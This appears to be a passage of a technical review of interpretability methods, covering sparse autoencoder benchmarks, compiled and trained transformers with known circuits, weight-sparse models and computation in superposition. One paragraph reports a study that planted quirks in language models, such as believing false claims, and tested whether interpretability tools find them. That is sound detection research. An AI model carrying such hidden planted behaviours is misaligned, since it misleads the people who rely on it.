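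This is a good reason to compare designs on the benchmark, especially since an autoencoder trains on it in 15 to 20 minutes. It is weaker evidence that the data resemble a language model's activations, because some of the patterns, such as the trade-off between precision and recall, would probably appear in many kinds of data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so they had to choose these settings without evidence.

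### Comparing autoencoders with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used simpler synthetic data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They matched each autoencoder to the data by giving it 3,200 latents, with 20 active at a time.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost nothing. The researchers suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK's recovery fell to 43%. The other three designs recovered 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them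 among the most common.

They then turned to real activations, mainly from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Since they had no true features to compare with, they tested whether the usual quality measures could distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random parts. The table gives results for BatchTopK. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most closely related to a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

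| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder stays close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict when the latent would be active. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained version and 88% for the version that stayed close to its random start.

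Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. No single baseline comes close on every measure. Across all the models and layers they tested, trained autoencoders had significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

The strongest baseline's good scores may also come partly from real learning, even though its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The researchers calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying this close to any of the 73,728 starting points. But a latent can stay within this limit and still learn a lot about a feature. If its starting direction is s and a feature at right angles to it is d, the direction 0.8s + 0.6d is allowed, and its similarity to the feature is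 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The two baselines with completely fixed parts are harder to dismiss. An autoencoder whose decoder directions were entirely random lost only 0.03 on the probing test. The researchers attribute this to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands, a few will be related to almost any concept by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that autoencoders trained on the activations of random and trained transformers had broadly similar quality scores across model sizes and layers. A good score on these measures is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found features that the transformer learned.

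### Why the recovery figures differ

Differences in data and scoring account for much of the difference among three results: almost complete recovery in 2022, an F1 score of 0.88 on SynthSAEBench, and a recovery rate of 7–9%.

The datasets differ greatly in how much their features interfere. Reading a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction picks up some error from every other active feature. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so with k features active at equal strength, the typical error is √((k − 1)/m) times the strength of the feature being read.

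| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture (2022) | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.13 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 |
| Sanity checks | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.44 |

SynthSAEBench has by far the most features, but interference is about twice as large in the sanity checks because they use so few dimensions. Interference makes the right solution harder to find, but it can't be the full explanation, since TopK recovered nearly every feature from the equal-frequency version of the same data.

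Feature probabilities in the sanity checks range from about 6% down to 0.0003%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the features are rarer than the rarest in SynthSAEBench. Finding one of these rarer features barely improves the average reconstruction.

The scores measure different things. The 7–9% is a share of all the true features, so every missed feature lowers it. The F1 score averages over latents, comparing each with the feature it matches best. A SynthSAEBench autoencoder with 4,096 latents could have a perfect F1 score while missing three-quarters of the 16,384 features.

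Studies still disagree on how the designs rank. Korznikov and colleagues tested four on SynthSAEBench, and TopK came first and Matryoshka last, with mean-max similarities of 0.83 and 0.38 at 100 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They used a modified training method that left their Matryoshka autoencoders with fewer inactive latents, and they allowed at most 45 active latents. The autoencoders probably differed in size too. If the 0.83 is an average over all 16,384 features, 4,096 latents could not have produced it, because most features would have to share a latent with several others. The ranking will remain uncertain until someone tests all the designs at the same size and scores them the same way.

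### Is synthetic data really easier?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test because, they argue, a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. They also argue that the problem must lie in the autoencoders and their training, because autoencoders fail even when the linear representation hypothesis is true. Researchers often blame that hypothesis when autoencoders do badly on language models.

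This reply is only partly convincing. The results show that autoencoders can fail even when all the features are linear, but they don't show that a language model's features are linear. A language model could easily have some nonlinear features while the autoencoder also fails on the linear ones.

Inferring failure on language models from failure on synthetic data also assumes that synthetic data is easier in every way that matters, which may not be true. The programs that generate the data choose feature directions without regard to which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues' small networks tended to place features that often occurred together at right angles, and features that never occur together can overlap without harm. A language model that arranged its features this way would have less harmful interference than random directions produce.

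The typical error also depends on the number of dimensions. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in Gemma-2-2B, but if there were 160, the error would be about 0.26, well below the 0.44 in the sanity checks. A design that fails at 0.44 might still work at 0.26, so the lower-bound argument is stronger for SynthSAEBench, where the error is 0.21, than for the sanity checks.

Success on synthetic data is much less informative, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept. TopK, for example, was clearly the best design on the synthetic data in the sanity checks, yet on Gemma-2-2B its random baselines were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

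#### When the assumptions are wrong

A more basic objection is that recovering sparse, linear features may be the wrong goal, since several of the toy networks in earlier sections represent information in other ways. The networks that learned modular addition place numbers on circles, which take two dimensions to represent. An autoencoder would have to cover each circle with several latents, each active on one arc, and a researcher might mistake these for separate features. The transformers trained on five hidden processes represent all five belief states on every input, so there is no small set of active features to find.

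Even when the features are sparse and linear, they may not be the ones the network uses. Looking back on the 2022 work, Sharkey suggested that autoencoders find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, which need not be the most important for what the network does. The two-neuron network that computes |x₁ − x₂| is a simple example. At most one of its neurons is active at a time, so an autoencoder trained on its hidden layer would find two clean latents, one per neuron. It would describe the activations correctly and score perfectly on recovery. But the output depends only on the sum of the two neurons, which cannot be learned from the autoencoder's loss because that loss doesn't include what the network does next. Transcoders, which are trained to predict a layer's output from its input, are one attempt to address this problem.

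## Transformers whose circuits are known in advance, from 2023

Recovering a network's features doesn't explain how the network combines them into circuits to reach an answer. To test methods that search for circuits, researchers need transformers whose circuits they already know. They can convert a program into weights or train a network to follow a program. More recently, researchers have trained transformers on ordinary text or code while severely limiting their neurons or connections, which should make the circuits easy to read.

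### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. RASP's elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Its select-aggregate operations choose which positions each position reads from and average their values, as an attention head does.

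The following program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects the current position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over them. For the input "xacx", the values are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
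|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled transformer's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, mostly one for each possible token and one for each position. An MLP layer looks up the token and writes `is_x` into the 13th dimension. An attention head in the next layer then calculates the average. At position 3, it gives equal scores to positions 1, 2 and 3 and a much lower score to everything else. The softmax turns the equal scores into weights of 1/3, so the head writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 into the 14th dimension. Attention and MLP layers always alternate, so the model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing.

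A program that sorts numbers has to count, for each number, how many others are smaller, but an attention head can only average. Tracr puts a marker at the start of every input, and the head attends equally to this marker and to the w smaller numbers. The marker's weight is then 1/(1 + w), from which an MLP layer calculates w. In the list 7, 2, 5, two numbers are smaller than 7, so the weight is 1/3 and the MLP layer gets 3 − 1 = 2. The 7 therefore goes in the third position.

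#### Why compiled weights are unrealistic

Compiled transformers differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Each variable also has its own dimensions in the residual stream, where it can be read off directly. A method might succeed on a compiled model by exploiting these properties.

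Lindner and colleagues accept this and call tests on compiled models a minimum bar. They add that some methods may depend on properties that only trained models have, so a method could fail on a compiled model and still work on a trained one.

"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" also compresses the residual stream to make its models more realistic. The layers stay frozen while a single matrix is trained to map the stream into fewer dimensions. The model that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" performed as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. With 8 dimensions, the compressed model kept `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly separate, discarded the dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", and stored the position numbers in superposition.

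The compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the compiled model. The compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The original program therefore no longer described the model exactly and couldn't serve as ground truth for it.

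### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train new networks by gradient descent to follow the compiled ones. They first assign each part of the program to a component of the new network, then use activation patching during training. Geiger and colleagues had introduced this training method as interchange intervention training.

Suppose the two inputs are "xacx" and "aaxx". If the program runs on the first input but takes `is_x` from the second, `is_x` changes from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1, 1), and the output changes from (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2) to (0, 0, 1/3, 1/2). The researchers make the same swap in the network at the MLP layer assigned to `is_x`, and train the network's weights until it gives the same output as the program.

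This does not stop other components from affecting the answer. For example, suppose component A computes 3x + 2, as it should, but B also adds x to the output and C subtracts it. If the researchers run the network on x = 1 and patch in A's output from a run on x = 4, the result is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is correct. Patching B instead gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the result should still be 5 because B is not supposed to affect it. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the components outside the circuit during training and penalise any change in the output.

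Gupta and colleagues made 86 networks in this way: 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2. The weights look much more like those of ordinary networks than compiled weights do. The team also ran a circuit-finding method at different settings and removed whatever it rejected. The resulting accuracies correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones.

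The circuits don't always work on their own, though. In the 16 main networks, patching a single component outside the circuit usually had no effect and never changed more than 9% of the outputs. But replacing all these components with their averages at once left accuracy between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks. For the network that counts "x" tokens, no output stayed within 0.05 of the correct fraction. Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing so many components pushes the activations outside their normal range. If so, the circuit still relies on the other components to supply roughly constant values, and a method that includes one of them in its answer isn't clearly wrong.

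#### How circuit-finding methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 networks:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and discarding those that make little difference.
- Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off. An edgewise version switches off connections instead.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes.
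- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) smooths these estimates by averaging several gradients.

The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above one outside it. The table compares ACDC's scores with other methods' scores. The middle column gives the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score for the other method, so 0.5 means neither has an advantage.

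| Other method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| SP | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |

ACDC clearly did better than EAP and ordinary SP. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that it beat edgewise SP but not EAP-IG, because only its difference from edgewise SP is statistically significant. But both differences are so small that it seems safer to treat ACDC, edgewise SP and EAP-IG as roughly equal on these tasks.

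An earlier comparison found no clear difference in performance between ACDC and SP. It relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, which may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues checked the accepted GPT-2 circuit and found that some attention heads outside it had larger effects than some inside it.

The training method may have influenced the new ranking too. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every patching test. SP and EAP both rely on gradients, so they might do better on ordinary networks. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' claim that methods that fail on their benchmark will not give faithful results on large models.

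Language models with planted behaviours provide similar evidence. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters to have quirks, such as treating false claims about baking cakes as true. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original training data than when they had added it afterwards. A planted circuit may likewise be easier or harder to find than one a network learns by itself.

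### Eight active neurons per layer

Each InterpBench network carries out a single algorithm, and Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on these networks because the networks have too few features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina wanted a testbed that processes natural language, so in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) they trained a five-layer model with a residual stream 256 numbers wide on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

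Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK step leaves only the eight most active ones on for each token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight vectors:

y = Σ aᵢvᵢ, summed over the eight active neurons

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its output vector. With so few neurons active at a time, each one should specialise. However, the restricted model needs eight times as many neurons per layer to reach the same loss as an ordinary model with 1,024.

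To measure how interpretable the neurons are, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 other passages would activate the neuron. Its accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.605 for the ordinary model with equal loss, where guessing would give 0.5. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity, not width. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

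*Sanity Checks* showed that a high score on this kind of test is weak evidence for an autoencoder's latents. The sparse model doesn't have this problem, because its neurons are parts of the network itself.

#### Circuits of a dozen neurons

Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons that could produce this prediction with all other MLP neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons kept 96% of the original probability. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others to the character's hunger, and later ones raise the score of "eat". Setting these eleven to zero instead reduced the probability to a fifth of its original value.

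They repeated the search for 15 other prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95% of the original probability, and the median was 12. These counts leave out the attention heads, so they do not describe the whole computation.

A set of neurons can also be enough for a prediction without being necessary. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror". But removing them left the word with 90% of its original probability, so other neurons must have been able to produce the same answer.

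#### Autoencoders and transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce what a layer does. It looks almost the same as a sparse autoencoder. If x is the input to an MLP layer and y its output, the two compute:

Autoencoder: ŷ = W_d TopK(Wₑy + bₑ) + b_d

Transcoder: ŷ = W_d TopK(Wₑx + bₑ) + b_d

The autoencoder receives y and has to rebuild it, while the transcoder has to predict y from x. The two-neuron network that computes |x₁ − x₂| shows why this matters. Its output is a single number, which an autoencoder can rebuild with one latent. A transcoder receives x₁ and x₂, so it needs at least two latents, one for when x₁ is larger and one for when x₂ is larger. This is how the network itself works. (A transcoder can still match a layer's outputs by a different mechanism, since this function also has a three-neuron solution.)

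Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the third layer of their sparse model, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself. The mean-max cosine similarity with the neurons' output vectors was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Random directions would score roughly 0.23, because with 8,192 to choose from, one is usually fairly close. Neither method recovered the vectors well, since these similarities correspond to angles of 45° and 62° respectively.

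The autoencoder's low score is surprising because the data fit its assumptions exactly, with every output a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list. If those vectors pointed in random directions, the typical interference would be about √(7/256) = 0.17, which is less than in SynthSAEBench. But the true vectors are not random, and some of the neurons probably tend to be active together.

The comparison seems biased towards the transcoder, which has almost the same design as the layer it imitates. To check this, Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active latents to 4 or 16 and tried BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions. The transcoder did better every time. This answers only part of the objection, since all these transcoders still consist of many sparsely active units, as the layer does. The experiment shows that transcoders are better at recovering sparse neurons that exist, but it is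 not yet known whether they are better at explaining the layers of ordinary models, which have no such neurons.

#### Does the neuron basis count as ground truth?

Korznikov and colleagues call the neurons an "operational ground truth" because they form a known sparse sum and are interpretable. The sum is certain because anyone with the weights can check which neurons were active and what each one added to the residual stream.

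It is much less certain that each neuron represents one feature. Bricken and colleagues had found polysemantic neurons even in networks with extremely sparse activations. A feature could also be spread over several neurons. If two neurons with output vectors at right angles always activate together with equal strength, an autoencoder could reasonably merge them into one latent that points diagonally between them. The test would count this as an error because the latent's similarity to each vector would be only 0.71, even though the latent might match a concept better than either neuron does.

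The neurons are therefore ground truth for how the layer computes its output, but not necessarily for what the model represents. This makes the test fairer to transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the layer's computation, than to autoencoders, which are used to find features in its output.

Korznikov and colleagues also used the known neurons to study superposition. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer mainly combined about 150 of the original neurons, and one mixed body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. This is what the theory of superposition predicts when a network has to compress a larger sparse one. The result doesn't show that ordinary language models become polysemantic in the same way, because they don't learn by copying a sparse network.

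### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited a network's connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few incoming and outgoing connections.

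They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. A pruning algorithm learned which nodes to delete, where a node is a neuron or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream. They fixed each deleted node at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on code.

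The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

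A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation because the researchers had not used the failure to find the circuit.

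Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt such models will ever match the most capable ones. They have also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They report preliminary work on training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. If this works, the sparse model could serve as an interpretable stand-in for the ordinary one.

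#### Circuits the model does not use

In a 2026 replication, a researcher trained weight-sparse models on short stories and tested them on three tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third. The pruned circuits looked interpretable, but the researcher questioned whether they show how the models work.

However, pruning could find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. In the original task, the model had to follow a clause about a man with "he" and one about a woman with "she", and the circuit for this had about 10 nodes. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" for men and "when" for women. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate.

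Other circuits got the right answers differently from the full model. One attention head attended strongly to the person's name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. It still copied only the name, because the remaining nodes were almost inactive on the other tokens. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

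The pruned circuits differed most seriously from the full model on new prompts. The model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. In every prompt used for pruning, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by identifying the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two methods give different answers when both people are of the same sex. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero. These circuits had used the second method, which the full model could not have been relying on.

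One explanation is that pruning searches directly for deletions that produce the right answer. A network has many nodes with partly opposing effects, and by choosing which to delete, the algorithm can put together a mechanism that the full model never uses. The normalisation step before the output can also help such a mechanism produce the right answer, because pruning makes the residual stream smaller and this step then amplifies whatever remains. When the researcher kept the scaling fixed at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger. Fixing the scaling brought the circuits' behaviour on the new prompts closer to the full model's for one model but further from it for another, so it isn't a complete solution.

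The replication shows that a small circuit with good accuracy may not be the one the model uses. This casts some doubt on the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller, because that figure depends on the pruning algorithm. But the replication does not show that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong. The researcher mostly set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and acknowledged that averages might have produced more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also used activation patching to check the circuits they described in detail.

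The Sparse Transformer's circuits need the same scrutiny. Korznikov and colleagues also searched for neurons that could reproduce a prediction with the others set to zero, and repeating the search with a nonsense target would be a simple way to check their method. A stricter test would remove many subsets of the neurons outside a circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary, and require the circuit to work each time.

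Researchers can also study the weights without pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in Gao and colleagues' code model, in a pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on stories, and in Pythia-70M. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models are interpretable on their own, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. However, a weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so an explanation of what it does on one kind of text may not hold on another.

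## Computing more functions than there are neurons, from 2024

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 to output absolute values had to store features and also compute a function of each one, using neurons that served several features. Researchers use the term "computation in superposition" for a layer that evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

Computing a function of two features takes more than storing them. Suppose x₁ is 1 when a text has just mentioned the first name "Marie", and x₂ is 1 when it has just mentioned the surname "Curie". To recall facts about Marie Curie, a model needs to compute whether both are 1, and no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ equals 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) does, but this approach needs one neuron for every pair that matters, unless pairs can share neurons.

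### Every pair at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how few neurons a network needs to compute the AND of every pair of features. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, so the obvious network, with one neuron per pair, needs 4,950.

The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron's output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active. The average output of the neurons whose subsets contain both features k and l indicates whether both are active.

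Suppose there are 1,000 neurons, and each neuron's subset includes each feature with probability 1/10. Then about ten neurons have both k and l in their subsets.

| Active features | Average of the ten neurons |
|---|---|
| k and l | 1 |
| k and one other | about 0.1 |
| Two others | about 0.01 |

The errors are small when few features are active, because a neuron gives a false signal only if its subset contains another active feature. With ten active features, including k but not l, the average rises to about 0.9.

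The number of neurons needed hardly depends on the number of features, n. The same 1,000 neurons could serve 1,000 features and their 499,500 pairs, except that about 20 pairs would by chance share no neuron. Avoiding such gaps takes somewhat more neurons, and Hänni and colleagues prove that the required width grows only as a power of log n. However, the formula in their proof contains (log n)⁸, which for n = 1,000 is already about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. The theorem describes what happens as n becomes very large, so we can conclude little from it about networks of ordinary size.

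If the inputs are themselves in superposition, their theorem gives a width of roughly √n for a single layer, ignoring logarithms, though the paper's abstract gives the larger figure n^(2/3). In a deeper network, small errors from one layer feed into the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with layers that reduce the error, and show that a network about n^(2/3) wide can carry out long sequences of logical steps on n features.

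Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents every pairwise AND, meaning that some weighted sum of its neurons approximates each one. A linear probe could therefore find "Marie and Curie" in a layer even if no later layer uses it. They suggest that this explains why a researcher in 2024 could train probes to read arbitrary combinations of concepts from language models. For the same reason, they doubt that models use all the features autoencoders find.

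### A lower limit on the neurons

A layer can store n sparse features in a number of dimensions proportional to log n, but Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) that computing with features takes far more dimensions.

The argument rests on counting the tasks a network might have to perform. Suppose a network takes in 1,000 features and must output them in the order its weights specify. There are 1,000! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes at least 1,067 weights. If they form a single square matrix, the network needs at least 33 neurons.

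In general, the weights need on the order of n log n bits, so the network needs about √(n log n) neurons if each weight has a fixed number of bits. A network with m neurons can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features of this kind. The same limit applies to n ANDs chosen from all possible pairs, even if the network is allowed to be wrong on some inputs. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) reports the same growth for a related task, where n facts require on the order of n log n parameters.

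Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with about √n log n neurons and a fixed number of layers. For most pairs, they choose a random set of neurons for each output, called an output channel, and send both of the output's inputs there. The network then adds the inputs and applies a threshold. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input its own random set, which works better for inputs that contribute to many outputs.

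The lower limit is consistent with the earlier result that a few neurons are enough for all pairs, because the two results have different requirements. Hänni and colleagues counted only the neurons in the layer and used a separate weighted sum to read each answer. Adler and Shavit also require the answers to fit back into a layer of the same width, so that the next step can use them.

The network their construction needs also grows steeply with the number of active inputs, v, because its size includes a factor of v2ᵛ. With ten active inputs, that factor exceeds 10,000. Real layers probably have more than ten active features, so they may not compute this way. However, Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh found output channels in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

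### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network that seemed to compute in superposition. It received 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each number xᵢ. A residual connection carried every xᵢ straight to the output, so the network's 50 neurons only had to compute the 100 ReLUs. To make the task more realistic, a fixed random matrix spread the inputs over a residual stream 1,000 numbers wide, and its transpose converted the stream back into 100 outputs.

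A network with 50 neurons can compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution. Braun and colleagues called the phenomenon compressed computation instead of computation in superposition because they suspected that it might depend less on sparse inputs than superposition should. Their experiments did not settle the question.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the low loss to the residual connection. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection alone carries an input of 1 into each of the other 99 outputs as an error of about 0.03, positive or negative. The squares of these errors add up to about 0.1, and the neurons can lower the loss by cancelling some of the errors.

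The neurons' real task was therefore to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where the "mixing matrix" M contains the corrections for these overlaps. Bhagat and colleagues varied the size of M and found that the network's advantage grew and shrank with it, and disappeared when they removed M. The neurons' directions also lay mainly in the part of the input space where M had its largest effects. Varying the suspected cause by degrees gives much better evidence than a single comparison, and the results leave little reason to think the original network computed 100 ReLUs.

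### Why the power of the error matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repaired the toy model by removing the residual connection and the random embedding, leaving 50 neurons without biases to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs, each active with probability p = 0.02. When trained on squared error, the network still learned half the features almost perfectly and did not learn the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well.

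A network with two features and one neuron shows the difference. The neuron can compute ReLU(x₁) and ignore x₂, or it can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and send half the result to each output. The table lists the error summed over both outputs and averaged over the two inputs.

| Arrangement | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature only | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
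| Shared | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Sharing replaces one large error with several small ones. This doesn't lower the total squared error, but it can lower the total fourth-power error, because halving an error divides its fourth power by 16.

The tie in squared error also holds for 100 features and 50 neurons. If one feature is active at a time with the value 1, no arrangement can bring the average squared error below 0.5, because every output is a weighted sum of the same 50 numbers. Learning 50 features and ignoring the other 50 gives an error of exactly 0.5. The tie doesn't by itself determine which arrangement training will produce, since inputs with several active features also matter, but it means sharing neurons between features has little benefit.

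With fourth powers, sharing can reduce the loss much more in the larger network, because the errors can spread over many outputs. In an idealised case, the active output is off by 0.5 and each of the other 99 by about 0.05. The fourth powers add up to 0.063, compared with an average of 0.5 for the network that ignores half the features. Making all the outputs larger reduces the total further. The trained network's outputs were about 0.81 of the correct value. Scaling the idealised outputs to that level raises the 99 small errors to about 0.08 but reduces the total to about 0.006. Under squared error, the same scaling would raise the total to 0.69.

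In the experiment, ignoring half the features gave a loss about 28 times that of the trained network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also measured how evenly the error was spread by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. If half the features have no error and the others all have the same error, this ratio is 1. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for powers of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the even spread doesn't depend on choosing exactly the fourth power.

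The 2024 paper reports that each feature's squared error was also far below that of a network ignoring half the features. But this figure covers only inputs where the feature is positive, so it leaves out the small errors on inactive outputs. When those are included, a network that shares neurons between features cannot have a lower total error than one that ignores half the features, on inputs with one active feature. Whether the small errors matter depends on the next layer. A ReLU with a negative bias could remove them, as it did in the ReLU output model of 2022. The network computes all 100 functions approximately, but calling this an efficient use of 50 neurons assumes that many small errors are better than a few large ones.

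### The code the network learned

The weights from the inputs to the neurons are either large and positive, averaging 0.34, or slightly negative, averaging −0.02. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the neurons with large weights from a feature that feature's codeword. Each codeword has 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When one feature is active with a positive value, only the neurons in its codeword are above zero. Two codewords share about 0.6 neurons on average, so different features are easy to tell apart.

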